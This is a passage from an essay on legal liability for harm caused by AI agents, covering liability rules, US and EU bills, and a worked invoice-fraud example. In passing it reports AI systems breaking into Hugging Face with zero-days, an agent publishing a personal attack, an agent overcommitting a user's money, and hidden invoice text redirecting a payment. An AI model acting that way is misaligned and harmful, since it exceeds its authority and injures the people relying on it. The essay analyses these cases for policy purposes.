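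Strict liability for the owners of hacked systems would also make one victim of an attack pay another. This is easier to defend when the owner ignored a well-known security hole. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the models reportedly used several zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that defenders do not yet know about. Strict liability would make a careful school or hospital pay for failing to fix a flaw it could not have found. Holding owners liable only when they neglect ordinary precautions would be fairer and would keep much of the incentive to secure their systems.

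### Dividing the bill

A legislature can make more than one party liable for the same harm. If several parties contribute to a harm, a court may hold them jointly and severally liable, so that the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them. Or it may hold them only severally liable, so that each pays its own share.

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI agent to steal $10 million, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the fraudster and 20% on the developer, for weak safeguards. The fraudster has no money. Under joint and several liability the developer pays the full $10 million. Under several liability it pays $2 million and the victims lose the rest.

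The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill (2026) would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, and would cancel contracts that move a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. a16z wants several liability only, where each defendant pays just its own share, along with caps on damages and a deadline for claims that runs from the product's release. The choice between joint and several liability and several liability alone can matter as much as who can be sued. If most wrongdoers cannot pay, several liability removes most of the damages a developer can expect to pay, and so most of its reason to delay. The AI LEAD Act would let deployers ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*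 (2025).

### Employees, animals and explosives

The law already makes some people pay for harm that others cause. An employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. If a delivery driver stops for coffee and hits a cyclist on the way, the employer normally still pays, because the stop was only a detour. But the employer does not pay if the driver takes the van to a wedding in another city, which lawyers call a frolic. Someone who hires an independent contractor generally does not pay for the contractor's wrongs either, because the contractor decides how to do the work.

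It is not obvious who would be the employer of an AI agent. The travel customer gave it the job, but the company running it trained or chose it, set its permissions and could have stopped it. Courts would have to decide which of these matters more, and the employment analogy does not help much.

Animal law is clearer, and holds the keeper liable rather than the breeder. If a farmer's cattle stray and trample a neighbour's crops, the farmer pays even if the fence was good, and the keeper of a tiger is liable on the same basis. Under the traditional rule for dogs, the keeper is liable in this way only if they knew that the particular dog was dangerous. Applied to AI, this approach would make the deployer pay, while a developer that has sold or published its model mostly would not, which is a poor result if the aim is to delay releases.

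The rule for explosives makes whoever carries out the dangerous activity pay, so applying it to AI requires deciding whether that activity is training a model, releasing it or running it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models, on the reasoning that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure a loss that large.

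*Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner, 2023) argues that no single rule will fit every case. One of its examples is a Hong Kong tycoon, Samathur Li Kin-kan, who sued an investment broker for $23 million after a trading computer called K1 lost his money, including over $20 million on one day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner say that under current law, nobody pays for a pure machine failure if the people involved did their duty. Where an algorithm works as someone's assistant, they would make its operator liable, as a principal is for an agent. But they think applying this rule everywhere would be unfair, since the risk sometimes comes from the programmers, the producers or a whole industry.

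### Sorting cases by who did the planning

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to choose among these analogies case by case. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together. Yao asks whether the harmful step was part of a plan the user had approved, and then applies the rule that courts use for people in a similar relationship.

| What the user and the AI did | Closest human case | Who would pay |
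|---|---|---|
| The user controlled every step | Someone using a tool | The ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply |
| The user set the goal and the AI chose the method | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, for high-risk steps the user never approved |
| The AI gave advice and the user acted on it | A professional relying on a consultant | The user, if the system was open about its uncertainty; otherwise the developer may be liable |
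| The AI drifted towards a goal of its own | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

In the second row, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks a general request for access does not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

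The third row covers the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They would bear most of the fault if ChatGPT had displayed a warning to check its citations. The fourth row covers a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm unprompted.

Some incidents change category partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and apparently had not seen the post. Yao would have the court examine the harmful step instead of labelling the whole incident. The agent's log should show whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller goals led from that goal to the attack, whether the agent had permission, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary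 without asking.

Yao's method is a sensible way to divide responsibility between a user and a company. It works less well as a way to make developers pay, because it relies on product liability when an agent drifts. In employment law, an employee on a frolic is liable for the harm they cause. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so Yao makes the developer liable by treating the ability to drift as a design defect. That brings back the arguments over what counts as a product and a defect, and it would not help the victim of a system that the developer never sold. The method also depends on a complete log, which the defendant may hold and someone running a model at home may never have kept.

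### Treating the model's acts as the company's own

A simpler proposal appeared in July 2026 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make anyone who deploys a model liable for what it does, as if they had done it themselves, regardless of who owns the hardware. Anthropic would be liable when it runs Claude on Google's computers, Google when it runs Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and a private individual when they run DeepSeek at home. A user who asks for a crime would be liable alongside the deployer, but if the model committed a crime while carrying out an innocent request, only the deployer would be liable.

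The post considers criminal liability as well as damages. Many crimes require intent, so courts would ask whether the AI had it, for instance by checking whether its written reasoning showed that it knew it was hacking. The post predicts that this would not shut companies down, since executives rarely go to prison for corporate crimes, but that fines would be large enough to make safeguards worth paying for.

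Most of the commenters' criticism concerned this part. One said that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches if the dog bites someone, but that prosecuting the owner for biting would be absurd. Others asked what a court should do with a model that leaves no written reasoning, or doubted that a jury would ever find that software had intended something. An individual could avoid the risk of prison by setting up a company just to run the model.

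Another commenter argued that the rule would change less than its author hoped. State law in the US usually does not punish a company for one employee's misconduct, and federal prosecutors' guidelines have much the same effect. If a human employee of OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably not have faced charges. The replies were that repeated misconduct could lead to prosecution, and that the employee would at least lose access to OpenAI's computers, whereas the company can keep running the model.

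The objections to criminal liability are strong, and the argument for using liability to buy time does not depend on it, because a company can respond to expected damages without anyone having to decide what a model intended. One commenter also gave a good reason to make civil liability independent of fault. Under negligence, a developer that studies its model's dangers and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to study them. A developer that must pay regardless of fault no longer has that reason to avoid the research.

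### The bills in Congress

The summer's break-ins led to several proposals in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also make suing developers easier, especially for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

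The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill was introduced on 1 October and would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable. Accounts of its standard differ. Roll Call's report on the announcement, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), says companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The difference is large because a reckless company must have known about a serious risk and ignored it, while under Stanciuc's version it need only have been careless.

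The SAFE AI Act is a much broader discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

| | Defendant | What triggers liability | Harm covered | Defences | Status in early December 2026 |
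|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm caused by its agent | Harm to third parties | Reasonable care is not one | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Reckless design or deployment, or a failure to set reasonable limits | Hacking | Having set reasonable limits | Reported as introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer | An unintended action by its model | Harm to third parties | Lack of intent is not one | Discussion draft |

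Of the three, the CLAIM Act best fits the argument for giving society time, because doing the usual tests would not free a developer from paying. The Hawley-Murphy bill may be easier to get through Congress. It would give a developer a reason to restrict one dangerous ability, but the developer could still release the model on schedule once it had reasonable limits in place. Under either bill, Hugging Face would have a better case than it has now, though under a recklessness standard it would have to show that OpenAI knew about a serious risk of escape and disregarded it.

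Under California's law AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Yao explains. The claimant still needs a basis for the claim, such as carelessness or a defect, and AB 316 does not settle how a developer and a user should split the damages.

### The Trump administration's preference for existing law

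The Trump administration supports liability but does not want new rules to create it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, just after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

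Existing law does not clearly make the creators liable. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to show when an agent acted by itself. Few precedents address how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

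Weil's article *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to the law. According to Stanciuc, Weil pointed out that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be answerable under today's rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at Hawley's Senate hearing, where he said he thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could both support claims. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

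Bessent's statement is also in tension with a "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum. Under that framework, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if creators are liable only for what their systems do unprompted. But that would exclude deliberate misuse, the harm many people most want extra time to prepare for.

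### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot see who is using the model, stop them or install a fix on their computers. A rule that makes the deployer pay still works if the deployer is a company with money, such as Google running Kimi on its own servers, but not if the person running the model is poor, anonymous or in a country that ignores the judgment. The victim can then either sue the developer or bear the loss.

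There is a reasonable case for suing the publisher, because it chose to release the model and could have foreseen some of what people would do with it. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. People can usually remove a published model's safeguards with a little further training, which Buterin calls a "speed-bump". Every publisher knows this, so it would be hard to call the alteration unforeseeable, and the publisher would probably remain liable.

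a16z objects that developers who are liable for misuse will want to limit what others do with their models, and so will be less likely to publish them. This prediction seems right, because a closed model earns money on each use while an openly published one usually doesn't. Suppose two equally capable models would each cause an expected $50 million of harm a year. A company that sells access to the closed one for $1 billion a year can pay this and carry on, and can cut the figure by blocking suspicious customers. The publisher of the open one has no revenue from most of its users and no way to block them, so the same rule might persuade it not to publish at all.

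The case for exempting publishers depends on what the model can do. a16z argues that open models increase competition and help people find and fix security problems, which is convincing for the great majority of them. But the rule is meant to discourage publication of a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and a delay is most valuable for models like that.

A threshold could separate the two. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the 2024 California bill a threat to open source, because its cost threshold was so high that it probably did not cover even Meta's Llama 3. But a cost threshold goes out of date quickly, as DeepSeek's cheap training run showed. The Future of Life Institute's other model bill also uses a harm threshold, limiting strict liability to catastrophes.

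Exempting publishers and making only deployers pay might speed up publication. One commenter on the LessWrong proposal warned that it would give developers an enormous incentive to release the weights of their riskiest models and let other people carry the liability. Another expected the reverse, because a business that can either run Kimi at its own risk or rent Claude at Anthropic's risk will choose Claude. Both effects could occur, with fewer businesses using open models while more dangerous ones become available to anyone. The availability of dangerous models matters more for buying time.

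Another suggestion in the same discussion was to punish the model. If it committed a serious crime, it would be illegal to run it or its close relatives for a set period, and large data centres might have to scan for copies. This ban could be enforced against open-weight models on rented servers, but not on home computers. It would also shut down every harmless product built on the model because of what one unrelated user had done with it, and it would not compensate the victim.

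### Defendants out of reach

Foreign publishers are difficult to sue. An American court may accept a claim against a Chinese developer, but if the company has no assets in the United States, a winning plaintiff would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A developer that expects this can largely ignore the claim.

Sometimes there is no particular wrongdoer. In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then mostly recovered. American authorities blamed one trader who had placed fake orders. Beckers and Teubner think most of the damage came from many similar trading algorithms reinforcing one another, each working correctly. They propose an industry-wide compensation fund for such losses. This would help the victims, but it would give any one company little reason to wait unless its contribution depended on the risk it added.

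Militaries are a more serious exception. Buterin thinks they are the most likely cause of a disaster involving superintelligent AI, and says that liability does not solve the problem of actors who are above the law. He also expects any safety rules to exempt a government's own forces and the companies that work closely with them.

American tort law already gives the armed forces and their contractors a lot of protection. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), property owners in North Carolina claimed that sonic booms from military planes had damaged their property. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute that lets people sue the federal government for damages does not cover strict liability, so applying strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to dynamite, would not by itself make the armed forces pay. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the court also protected contractors from claims over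 the design of military equipment if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had passed on any dangers it knew about. A developer that builds a hacking system to a military's specifications may therefore have much less reason to wait than one that sells a similar system to banks.

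## What developers and deployers would have to do

A company that expects to pay for the harm its AI system causes will look for ways to reduce it. Suppose a property manager collects rent on a few hundred flats for their landlords and pays the plumbers, roofers and boiler engineers. It buys an AI agent that reads each invoice, checks it against the work ordered and pays it. The property manager is the deployer, the company that trained the model and built the agent is the developer, and the user is a bookkeeper who types instructions each morning.

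One day the bookkeeper tells the AI agent to "clear all outstanding invoices". One of them is a fake roofing bill from a criminal, who has added small print falsely telling the agent that head office has approved new bank details. The agent sends $180,000 of one landlord's money to the criminal, who disappears.

### From training to repair

Before release, the developer could have attacked its own agent with the tricks that fraudsters use on human bookkeepers, such as duplicate invoices and urgent requests from a fake boss. It could also have tried hidden instructions, to which language models are particularly vulnerable. In a negligence case, a court would compare the developer's tests with those a reasonable developer would have run. Under strict liability, the developer would save money whenever testing prevented a fraud. The property manager could run a cheaper test by giving the agent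 last year's invoices, with no access to the bank, and counting its mistakes.

Testing will miss some tricks, so both companies would also limit what the agent can do. The developer, which chooses the defaults, could ship an agent that cannot pay a new bank account until someone has confirmed the details by phone. The property manager could cap each payment and give the agent access to only a week's worth of money. Here the manager had raised the cap from $5,000 to $250,000 because the confirmations were slowing everyone down. Liability is supposed to change decisions like this one, which save the manager time but leave a landlord with the risk.

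A cap helps only if someone properly checks the payments above it, and a person approving 200 invoices in an afternoon will approve most of them without checking. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law mostly about other kinds of decision, usefully defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. For the roofing bill, that would mean opening the invoice and ringing the roofer. If one large payment in 2,000 is fraudulent and the average loss is $40,000, a check that always catches the fraud is worth up to $20 a payment, but a manager that doesn't expect to bear the loss would not spend that much.

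Each company would also try to make the other pay. The developer's terms might limit its liability to the fees it has received, while the manager would want an indemnity, meaning a promise that the developer will cover whatever the manager has to pay out. The landlord, who signed neither document, can still sue both companies. But a developer that has passed the whole risk to its customers has less reason to run another month of tests, unless those customers demand a lower price. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the product liability directive discussed earlier, prevents any contract from reducing what a company owes an injured person. It lets a small software firm and a manufacturer using its software agree that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from the firm.

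After release, the developer can see patterns across its customers. If the same hidden text turns up at forty firms in a week, each firm sees only one odd bill, but the developer could recognise an attack. Liability gives it a reason to look, because each further fraud may add to the damages it owes. The property manager can compare its bank statement with its work orders every evening, while the bank may still be able to recall a fraudulent payment. The developer and the property manager would both keep logs, partly to find faults and partly to show a court that someone else was at fault.

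Liability does much less to encourage incident reports. The manager would have to tell the landlord, but a public account of how the fraud worked would help the landlord's lawyer as well as other firms that use the agent. A company worried about damages may publish as little as it can. This weakens the argument that liability buys society time, because people cannot build defences against attacks they have not heard about. A legal duty to report incidents would probably work better than the threat of a lawsuit.

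Finally, the developer has to repair the agent or withdraw it. A jury is unlikely to sympathise with a developer that keeps selling an agent it knows will obey a line of small print. Under American evidence rules, claimants generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the company had been careless, so the developer has one less reason to hesitate. Testing and withdrawal are the precautions most likely to affect when a capability is available, while most of the others make an agent safer once it is in use.

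### Which precautions the law requires

AI legislation requires few of these precautions. A company that skipped the others would risk having to pay damages but would not be breaking an AI statute.

| Precaution | Where an AI statute requires it | The agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard testing | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary, unless the developer's own model is in that class |
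| Spending caps | No general requirement | Voluntary |
| Human review | Colorado, when someone challenges a decision about housing, work, credit and similar matters | Voluntary |
| Logs and other records | Colorado, for the same decisions; EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | Probably voluntary |
| Incident reports | California and the EU AI Act, for serious incidents with the most capable models | Voluntary for an ordinary fraud |
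| Security updates | Not required by the EU product liability directive, but the maker may be liable for harm if it fails to supply them | Prompted by damages |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not paying a roofer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that regulators gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. They can now demand information from developers and fine them. The Californian duty comes from SB 53, a 2025 law that also makes frontier developers disclose their safety frameworks, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

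### Colorado's duties on both companies

Colorado's law would matter to the property manager if the agent also scored people applying for flats. A much broader act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, after what *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) describes as mounting concern about overregulation. The new act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date that still stood when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reviewed it on 20 November.

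Under the new act, the developer must tell the property manager what the agent is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it. It must also give notice of updates likely to change the results. The manager must tell applicants that it uses the agent. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language how the agent contributed to the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Both companies must keep records for at least three years. Banks that use AI to refuse loans will have similar duties, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

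Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Even so, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the Chamber that this promise would not bind future decisions.

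A rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination under older laws. The court would divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer would be liable only for uses it had intended, advertised or agreed to. In general, neither company could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

### Proving what went wrong

The landlord who lost $180,000 would probably sue both companies for negligence. The property manager clearly owed a duty, because it was looking after the landlord's money. The developer would argue that it had no duty to prevent a purely financial loss to a stranger. If the court found that both owed a duty, the landlord would have to show what each company did wrong and that this caused the loss.

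The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened anyway. Apart from the criminal, this loss had three sources: a model that followed instructions in an invoice, a $250,000 cap, and a bookkeeper who told the agent to pay everything. The developer will blame the cap and the manager will blame the model, and both may be right. A loss can have several causes, and the landlord does not have to single out one party.

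*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material for the report. The user asked for nothing illegal, the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how each person and system influenced the others, and treat a system's safeguards as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This could help in a case like the roofing fraud, because a court doesn't need to understand the model's parameters to see that the agent lacked a check on new bank details. However, companies might add safeguards that impress a court but prevent little harm.

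Software also offers a kind of evidence that the Dyers could not get for their basement, because an expert can run the event again. Suppose a copy of the agent pays the fake bill in 30% of reruns. After the extra training that a careful developer would have given it, it pays in 12%. If the training never creates a fraud that would not otherwise have succeeded, the chance that its absence caused this particular loss is

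(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = (30 − 12) / 30 = 60%

where p₀ is the failure rate of the actual agent and p₁ is the rate with proper care. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so 60% would be enough. But if the training only cut the rate to 20%, the answer would be 33%. The claim against the developer could then fail, even though its carelessness had made the fraud half as likely again. A developer that expects courts to reason like this has too little incentive to make moderate improvements.

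The expert can only do this if someone has kept the right records.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, in working order | Developer | Whether the agent pays the fake bill again |
| Test results from before release | Developer | What the developer knew |
| Permissions and caps, with the date of every change | Deployer, and the developer for the defaults | Who removed the $5,000 cap |
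| The user's instructions | Both | Whether the bookkeeper asked for anything unusual |
| The invoice as the agent received it, with any hidden text | Deployer | Whether the criminal's message changed the payment |
| Every action and approval, with times | Both | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |

The old model may be the hardest to preserve. Developers often replace models and have little reason to keep an old one running for somebody else's lawsuit. The agent's written reasoning could also be useful, but it does not always match what produced the agent's behaviour.

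### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Most of these records belong to the companies the landlord is suing. American claimants can demand relevant documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Many European countries give claimants weaker rights to obtain documents, but the new product liability directive strengthens those rights.

It would not help the landlord, because it does not cover pure financial loss. But suppose the agent had also wrongly blocked a payment to a boiler engineer, who then cancelled a safety check, and the boiler poisoned a tenant with carbon monoxide. The tenant could sue the developer, as the agent's manufacturer, for personal injury.

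The tenant would first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the blocked payment and the cancelled visit. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The court can require the developer to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and the developer may have to compile new documents from its data. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

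A court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. This second presumption may not help the tenant, because defects in payment software do not typically cause poisoning.

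A further presumption, more promising for AI cases, applies if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, perhaps because the tenant would have to explain a model's inner workings. The tenant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to prove the difficulty itself. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. They apply mainly to claims against manufacturers and importers, so the directive usually would not cover the property manager, which set the agent's permissions.

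### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a second directive in September 2022 that would have covered people like the landlord. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) argued that AI's complexity and opacity could make proving fault so expensive that some victims would never claim. The rules would have applied to claims against deployers as well as developers, for any type of damage and by any victim, including companies.

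Under the text of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a victim could have asked a court for evidence about a high-risk system before suing, once the company had refused to provide it. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. And a court would have presumed a link between a company's fault and what the AI did if three conditions held:

- The company had broken a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of damage.
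- It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the AI's output.
- The output had led to the damage.

The landlord could use this presumption to connect the raised cap to the payment. But the agent was probably not a high-risk system. In that case the special disclosure power would not apply, and the presumption would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The landlord would also need to identify a legal duty that the company had broken. The directive would have made some cases easier, but it did not impose strict liability. The Commission left that question for a review five years after countries had adopted the rules. Most businesses that answered its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate.

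The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Two months later, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

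The break-ins of 2026 reopened the argument over AI liability. In a debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). This would go further than the 2022 text and be more useful to a company in Hugging Face's position. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

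*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments had shown "a big reluctance". He pointed to the AI Act and the product liability directive as partial cover. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already objected that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating anyone. The landlord's case supports his objection, because neither the Act nor the product liability directive would return the $180,000.

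The split did not entirely follow party lines. The German conservative Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, proposed international AI inspections along with liability requirements. But a majority in Parliament could not revive the directive alone, since the Commission would have to propose it again and national governments would have to accept it.

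### Three ways of setting the standard

Even with better access to evidence, a developer cannot know in advance how much testing is enough, because under negligence a court decides afterwards. The court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested for hidden instructions, and the answer can change as attacks become better known. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking weather radios, although few tugs carried them. The risk of such a ruling gives a company some reason to do more than its rivals.

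With a safe harbour, companies know more clearly what they must do to limit their liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers from many claims over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI for their clients. In return, developers would have to publish how they designed and tested the model, document its known failures and keep that information up to date. Developers who acted recklessly would lose the protection. The bill might cover an accountant's use of the payments agent for a client, but probably not its use by the property manager's bookkeeper.

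Under Colorado's 2024 act, companies that met its requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The law that replaced it offers no such protection, and complying with it is not a defence to claims under other laws. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence to some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Mills reports that under the version signed in 2026, the state certifies independent organisations to check companies' safety claims.

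A safe harbour can go out of date. Suppose the standard doesn't cover hidden instructions, and criminals start using them two months after an agent is released. While the fraud spread, the developer would owe little and have little financial reason to withdraw the agent. This makes a safe harbour the weakest of the three approaches for buying time, unless the standard requires something like a slow release or early access for defenders.

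Under strict liability, no court has to judge the precautions, so the developer decides which further tests are worth their cost. The court would still have to decide how the developer and deployer should share the loss.

### The incentive not to know

Negligence law can discourage a company from studying its risks, as a commenter on the LessWrong proposal pointed out. If the developer's engineers had warned in a memo that small print in an invoice could redirect a payment, the memo might be the landlord's best evidence against the developer.

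The standard reply is that negligence also covers risks a company should have known about. Whether that is enough depends on how often courts notice that a developer skipped a test. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent has a flaw that would do $10 million of harm. A $100,000 test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $2 million. Testing therefore costs the developer $300,000 on average, including the one-in-ten chance of paying for the repair. Without the test, the expected harm is $1 million, so testing is worthwhile for society.

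If courts would blame the developer for the missing test only one time in five, skipping it costs the developer an average of $200,000, less than the $300,000 cost of testing. The developer has a financial reason to test only if the chance of being blamed is above 30%. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $1 million, so it would test. The objection to negligence is therefore strongest for new hazards, where no court has yet decided what developers should look for.

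Strict liability only partly solves the problem, because the landlord would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss. The developer would have reason to study its model, but could also gain from keeping poor logs. The European directive partly addresses this by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks the logging the law requires, or if the company withholds evidence. But if no law required the payments agent to keep logs and the developer never made any, the developer would have nothing to withhold. The landlord would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

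Mandatory records can also fail if the law doesn't require companies to investigate. Colorado's act requires developers to tell deployers about "known" risks, but not to test for unknown ones. A duty to test and record the results would be better. Texas has tried to reward testing with a law, in force since January 2026, that gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation by testing. That defence applies when the state attorney general enforces the law, and would not protect the developer from a claim by the landlord.

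Developers and deployers would also have to keep the records long enough for injured people to use them in court. Colorado requires at least three years, and the EU AI Act requires at least six months for logs from high-risk systems. The European product liability directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product's release, and for 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. A developer could therefore lawfully delete its logs years before an injured person sues.

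## How expected damages change the decision to release

Expected damages can delay the release of an AI system in two ways. The developer may need longer to make the system safer, or it may decide that even a tested system with every sensible safeguard would, for now, cost more in claims than it would earn. The second effect depends heavily on which liability rule applies.

### Care and activity

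The standard economic comparison of the two rules comes from Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A driver chooses a care level x, such as how slowly to drive, and an activity level y, the number of miles. Each mile does expected harm l(x) to pedestrians, which falls as the driver takes more care. If a(x, y) is what the driving is worth to the driver, after the trouble of being careful, the net benefit to drivers and pedestrians together is

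a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the driver pays pedestrians y × l(x), so the driver's payoff equals this expression. The level of care and number of miles that are best for the driver are therefore also best overall.

Under negligence, a court sets a required level of care, x̄, and a driver who meets it pays no damages. The driver's payoff from driving y miles is then just a(x̄, y). The driver therefore takes the required care but keeps adding miles until another would bring no benefit, even though each mile does l(x̄) of harm to others. In Shavell's example, people go for a drive "on a mere whim" because they are not liable for the remaining risk to pedestrians.

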